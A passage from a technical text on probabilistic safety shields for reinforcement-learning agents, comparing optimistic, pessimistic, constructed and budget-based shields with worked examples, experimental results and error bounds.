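The proof uses a fork, which we can picture as a warehouse with two loading bays. The system sends a robot to the left or right bay with probability 0.5 each. In either bay, the robot can drive slowly, which is safe, or fast, which always ends in a crash. The requirement is ν = 0.5. A policy that drives fast in only one bay has a risk of 0.5 and meets the requirement, but a policy that drives fast in both always crashes.

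The shield has to block some safe policy. Suppose the robot arrives in the left bay and tries to drive fast. If the shield blocks this, it interferes with the safe policy that drives fast only on the left. If the shield allows it, it has to block fast driving in the right bay, since otherwise a robot that drives fast in both bays would always crash. This interferes with the safe policy that drives fast only on the right.

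A shield has information only about the current run, but a policy's risk also depends on what the robot would have done in the other bay. For other values of ν, Heck and colleagues add a random step before the fork. With ν = 0.1, for example, the run could go straight to a bad state with probability 0.05, enter the fork with probability 0.1, and otherwise end safely. The total risk is then at most 0.1 exactly when the risk in the fork is at most 0.5.

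### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield has no information about the other branches, so it assumes that the agent would have taken the safest actions there. It adds up the excesses along the current path, each multiplied by the probability of reaching that point, and allows the next choice as long as the total is at most ν − V(s₀).

In the three-state chain with ν = 0.2, this allowance is 0.1. The first risky action uses 0.09 and passes. The second would bring the total to 0.09 + 0.9 · 0.09 = 0.171, so the shield blocks it, and the run's risk is 0.19. In the fork, the allowance is 0.5. The robot reaches each bay with probability 0.5, and driving fast there has an excess of 1, so the total is 0.5 in either bay. The shield allows fast driving in both, and the robot always crashes.

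The pessimistic shield assumes the highest possible risk on the other branches. It starts from the highest risk that any policy could have and adds up how much the agent's choices have reduced it. It allows a risky choice only once the total reduction brings the worst case down to ν. In the chain, the worst case is 0.271, so the agent has to reduce it by 0.071. The risky action in s₀ doesn't reduce it, so the shield replaces that action with the safe one, which reduces it by 0.081. The shield then allows the risky action in s₁, and the run's risk is again 0.19. In the fork, the shield blocks fast driving in both bays.

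The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, and the pessimistic shield always keeps the risk within ν. Both need to store only a running total, not the whole history. But in the experiments the pessimistic shield allowed almost exactly the same actions as the classical one, and the optimistic shield blocked very little. For one agent in the largest model, with ν = 0.2, the measured risk reached 0.586 under the optimistic shield.

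### Constructing a shield from recorded choices

A less cautious shield can still guarantee ν if it fixes in advance how to distribute the permitted risk. In the fork, it could allow fast driving only on the left or only on the right. It could also allow fast driving with probability up to 0.3 on the left and up to 0.7 on the right. Heck and colleagues call such a shield saturated, because it cannot allow any further policy without breaking the guarantee.

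They have no algorithm that computes a saturated shield directly, but they can approach one by using records of what the agent wants to do:

1. Start with a shield that allows only the safest actions.
2. Take a recorded choice together with the history that led to it, and add both to what the shield allows.
3. Compute the highest risk of any policy that the enlarged shield would allow, assuming the safest actions wherever the records say nothing.
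4. Keep the addition if this risk is at most ν. Otherwise discard it, and continue with the next record.

If the first record shows the robot driving fast on the left, the worst-case risk rises from 0 to 0.5 and the shield keeps the addition. A later record of fast driving on the right would raise the risk to 1, so the shield rejects it. If the records came in the opposite order, the shield would allow fast driving on the right instead. An unimportant early choice can therefore use up allowed risk that the agent needs later.

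#### Updating between episodes or at every step

The designer can build such a shield either offline from a log or online while the agent is working. The online shield learns from one episode to the next and does not look ahead. It starts without any records and blocks a risky choice the first time the agent proposes it. After the episode, it goes through the steps above and may allow that choice from the next episode on.

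Updating the shield as soon as the robot proposes a choice avoids blocking choices that could be approved at once, but the procedure as a whole can be unsafe even though each shield is safe on its own. If the robot arrives on the left and proposes driving fast, the shield adds that choice, finds a worst-case risk of 0.5 and allows it. If the robot had arrived on the right instead, the shield would have added fast driving there, found the same 0.5 and allowed it too. The procedure therefore lets the robot crash in either bay.

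An update during the run lets the shield allocate the permitted risk after the robot's bay is known. If the shield updates only between episodes, it fixes its decisions for both bays before the random step, so the risk of each episode stays within ν. The risk still compounds over many episodes.

### How the shields compared in 2026

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on a corridor with slippery cells (15 states), two drone-delivery tasks (1,859 and about 87,000 states) and a power-management problem (797 states) in which a device has to serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out. The minimal risk at the start is zero in all four.

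The table shows results for an agent trained only for reward. Each cell for a shield gives the shielded agent's risk and the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

| Model | ν | Risk without shield | Classical shield | Additive rule | Constructed online | Constructed offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0; 2.0% | 0; 2.0% | 0.100; 20.4% | 0.100; 20.2% |
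| Power management | 0.01 | 0.479 | 0; 77.1% | 0.479; 100% | 0.010; 79.0% | 0.010; 79.2% |
| Small drone task | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0; 20.7% | 0.240; 100% | 0.160; 53.8% | 0.200; 65.6% |
| Large drone task | 0.2 | 0.912 | 0; 16.0% | 0.139; 91.5% | 0.197; 73.3% | 0.200; 74.3% |

In the power-management model, the additive rule blocked nothing and left the risk at 0.479, nearly 48 times the limit. Each choice stayed within the permitted excess, but the small excesses added up. In the corridor, the same rule blocked as much as the classical shield. In the large drone task, it allowed more than either constructed shield and stayed within ν. The rule does not guarantee that bound, so a designer could confirm it only by checking the shielded agent afterwards.

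The 0.479 and the online shield's 0.010 are not quite comparable, because Heck and colleagues calculated the first by model checking but estimated the second from simulated episodes of 50 steps. The optimistic shield also blocked nothing in this model, yet its simulated risk was only about 0.165, probably because the simulations stopped before many of the failures. The offline shield's risk was also 0.010, and comparing it with the 0.479 is fairer because Heck and colleagues calculated both by model checking.

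The constructed shields gained most where the agent often repeated the same histories. For an agent that chose at random in the small drone task, they allowed 72.2% of choices, the same as the classical shield. Such an agent rarely produces the same history twice, so records of past histories seldom apply. A version that considers only the current state allowed 81.2% for the same agent and task with ν = 0.2. In the large drone task, however, this version allowed the reward-seeking agent no more choices than the classical shield did.

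With a log of about 40,000 steps, the offline shield came close to its final permissiveness in most cases. The online shield handled 700 to 1,800 decisions a second, including simulation time, compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for the classical shield. Longer episodes slowed the online shield down. In the small drone task, it handled 2,200 decisions a second with 10-step episodes and about 300 with 200-step episodes.

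Memory use depended more on the stored histories than on the number of states. The online shield needed 432 MB for the small drone task and 99 MB for the large one, while the threshold shields never needed more than 14 MB. In the power-management model, ignoring the history reduced the offline shield's memory use from 391 to 27 MB.

### Carrying a risk budget

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* guarantees ν in a different way, by making the remaining permitted risk part of the state. The agent starts with a budget of ν. With each action, it also decides how large its budget will be in each possible next state, under two conditions:

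- The average of the next budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, may not exceed the current budget.
- No state may receive a budget below the stored upper bound on its minimal risk. A bad state therefore always needs a budget of 1.

The average budget starts at ν and never rises. Since the budget is 1 in every bad state, the probability of being in one never exceeds ν. This is the same accounting argument with the budget in place of V. Some action always fits the budget because the upper bounds are inductive.

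In the three-state chain with ν = 0.2, a risky first action uses 0.1 · 1 = 0.1 of the budget on the possible bad outcome. The remaining 0.1 goes to s₁, which the agent reaches with probability 0.9, so its budget there is 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.111. The safe action in s₁ requires 0.1, which is within the budget. The risky action requires 0.19, which exceeds it, but the agent may still take that action about 12% of the time, since 0.88 · 0.1 + 0.12 · 0.19 ≈ 0.111. The run's risk is then 0.2, the maximum allowed. If the agent takes the safe action in s₀ instead, it keeps its budget of 0.2 and can take the risky action in s₁.

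In the fork, the agent must divide its budget of 0.5 before it knows which bay it will enter. It can give one bay 1 and the other 0, or give each bay 0.5 and drive fast half the time in both. The shield no longer needs an assumption about what the agent would have done in the other bay, because the agent has already committed to a budget for each.

This is consistent with the impossibility proof, which concerns shields that see only the agent's proposed actions. A budget shield needs an agent that also proposes budgets, so the designer cannot attach it unchanged to an existing policy that proposes only actions.

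Budgets are also more flexible than equal shares. If a run has 100 steps and ν = 0.05, equal shares limit each step to 0.0005 and block an action with an excess of 0.04, even if the agent takes no other risk. A budget would allow that action, which uses 0.04 of the total 0.05.

In the 2025 experiments, a shielded agent trained with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm stayed within the limit throughout training and testing in all six environments. The environments had between 81 and about 100,000 states, and the limits ranged from 0.001 to 0.05. In most environments, the shielded agent learned slightly more slowly than an unshielded one. It learned much more slowly in two bridge-crossing tasks, where the direct route to the goal was too dangerous and the agent had to find a detour.

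Hamel-De le Court and colleagues extend the method to models whose transition probabilities are known only to lie within ranges. The average of the next budgets must then stay within the current budget even under the worst probabilities in those ranges. They prove that the shield admits exactly the policies that are safe for all probabilities in the ranges. If the designer is 95% confident that the true probabilities lie within the ranges, the shield's guarantee of ν holds with the same confidence.

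*ProSh* (2025) uses budgets without a known model, but it budgets expected discounted cost, and its conditions hold only approximately. A limit on discounted cost is weaker than the same limit on probability because later harm counts for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, harm after 100 steps is weighted by about 0.37, so a cost limit of 0.05 would permit that harm with a probability of about 0.14.

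### Adding up the errors

All these guarantees hold for the model. To get a bound for the real system, we can apply the accounting rule to the model's values, V̂ and Q̂, with next states drawn from the real distribution. If the model's distribution over next states is within ε of the real one in total variation distance, the real average of V̂ after an action is at most Q̂ + ε. Each uncertain step therefore adds at most ε to the bound, as in the kε bound on a single risk figure.

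Suppose a delivery takes a robot through ten crossings, and the requirement is ν = 0.05. At each crossing the robot makes one decision, then either crashes or gets through. All its other moves are deterministic. Every shield in this example uses an additive rule that limits each decision's excess to 0.001. All the figures in this example are invented for illustration.

A precomputed shield covers the whole delivery. To make the table fit, its designer merged states, so the model's crash probability can be off by up to 0.002 at each crossing. Estimating the probabilities from data adds a margin of 0.001. A lookahead shield keeps most of the details lost in merging, so the merging error falls to 0.0005. But the same data must cover four times as many cases, which doubles the estimation margin to 0.002.

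The lookahead shield checks only one crossing ahead. Some aisles lead to crossings where even the safest action has a risk of 0.004, and a shield that assumes zero risk at the edge of its horizon leaves this out when the robot chooses an aisle. Each of the nine later crossings can therefore add as much as 0.004 to the calculated risk. A lookahead shield with stored upper bounds includes this risk in its first calculation. Its starting figure is higher than the table's because the bounds come from a coarse model.

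| Contribution to the bound | Precomputed table | Lookahead, zeros at the edge | Lookahead, stored upper bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk computed at the start | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.008 |
| Ten free choices | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Risk beyond the horizon | 0 | 0.036 | 0 |
| Model error at ten crossings | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Sampling error at ten crossings | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
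| Chance that a sampling margin is wrong | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Total | 0.046 | 0.0725 | 0.044 |

The precomputed table and the lookahead with stored bounds both meet ν = 0.05 by small margins. The lookahead with zeros at the edge does not. A stricter threshold would not fix this, because blocking every optional risk would lower the probability by only 0.010. The lookahead needs a longer horizon, or upper bounds at the edge instead of zeros.

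Four times as much data would halve the sampling errors, reducing the total to 0.041 for the precomputed shield and 0.034 for the lookahead with stored bounds. The precomputed shield's largest term would then be the error from merging states, which more data cannot reduce. The figures in the table are optimistic for most systems, because by Hoeffding's inequality even a single crossing takes about 3.8 million observations for a margin of 0.001 with a failure probability of 0.001.

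The term for the free choices is different when a shield checks actions by simulation. If all n simulated runs must stay safe, an action with true risk q under the backup policy passes with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the check adds at most q(1 − q)ⁿ to the run's risk. This bound is small for very dangerous actions, which almost never pass, and for very safe ones, which carry little risk. With 299 simulations, the worst case is q = 1/300, which adds about 0.0012. Ten checks therefore add at most about 0.012, close to the 0.010 in the table.

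This counts random error in the simulations as part of the probability of harm, and it requires new simulations for every check. To keep the contribution of 100 checks to that probability below 0.01, the shield needs about 3,700 simulations per check. Bastani and colleagues' method with equal shares needs about 76,000 per check, but it gives 95% confidence that no check in the run has passed an action above its limit.

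The total of 0.044 per delivery compounds to a bound of about 0.89 on the probability of at least one crash in 50 deliveries. The 0.001 for a wrong sampling margin counts only once, because all 50 deliveries use the same data, but the rest applies to every delivery. Keeping the probability of any crash across all 50 below 0.05 would require a bound of about 0.001 per delivery. Even in the better of the two cases, the model error alone is five times that.
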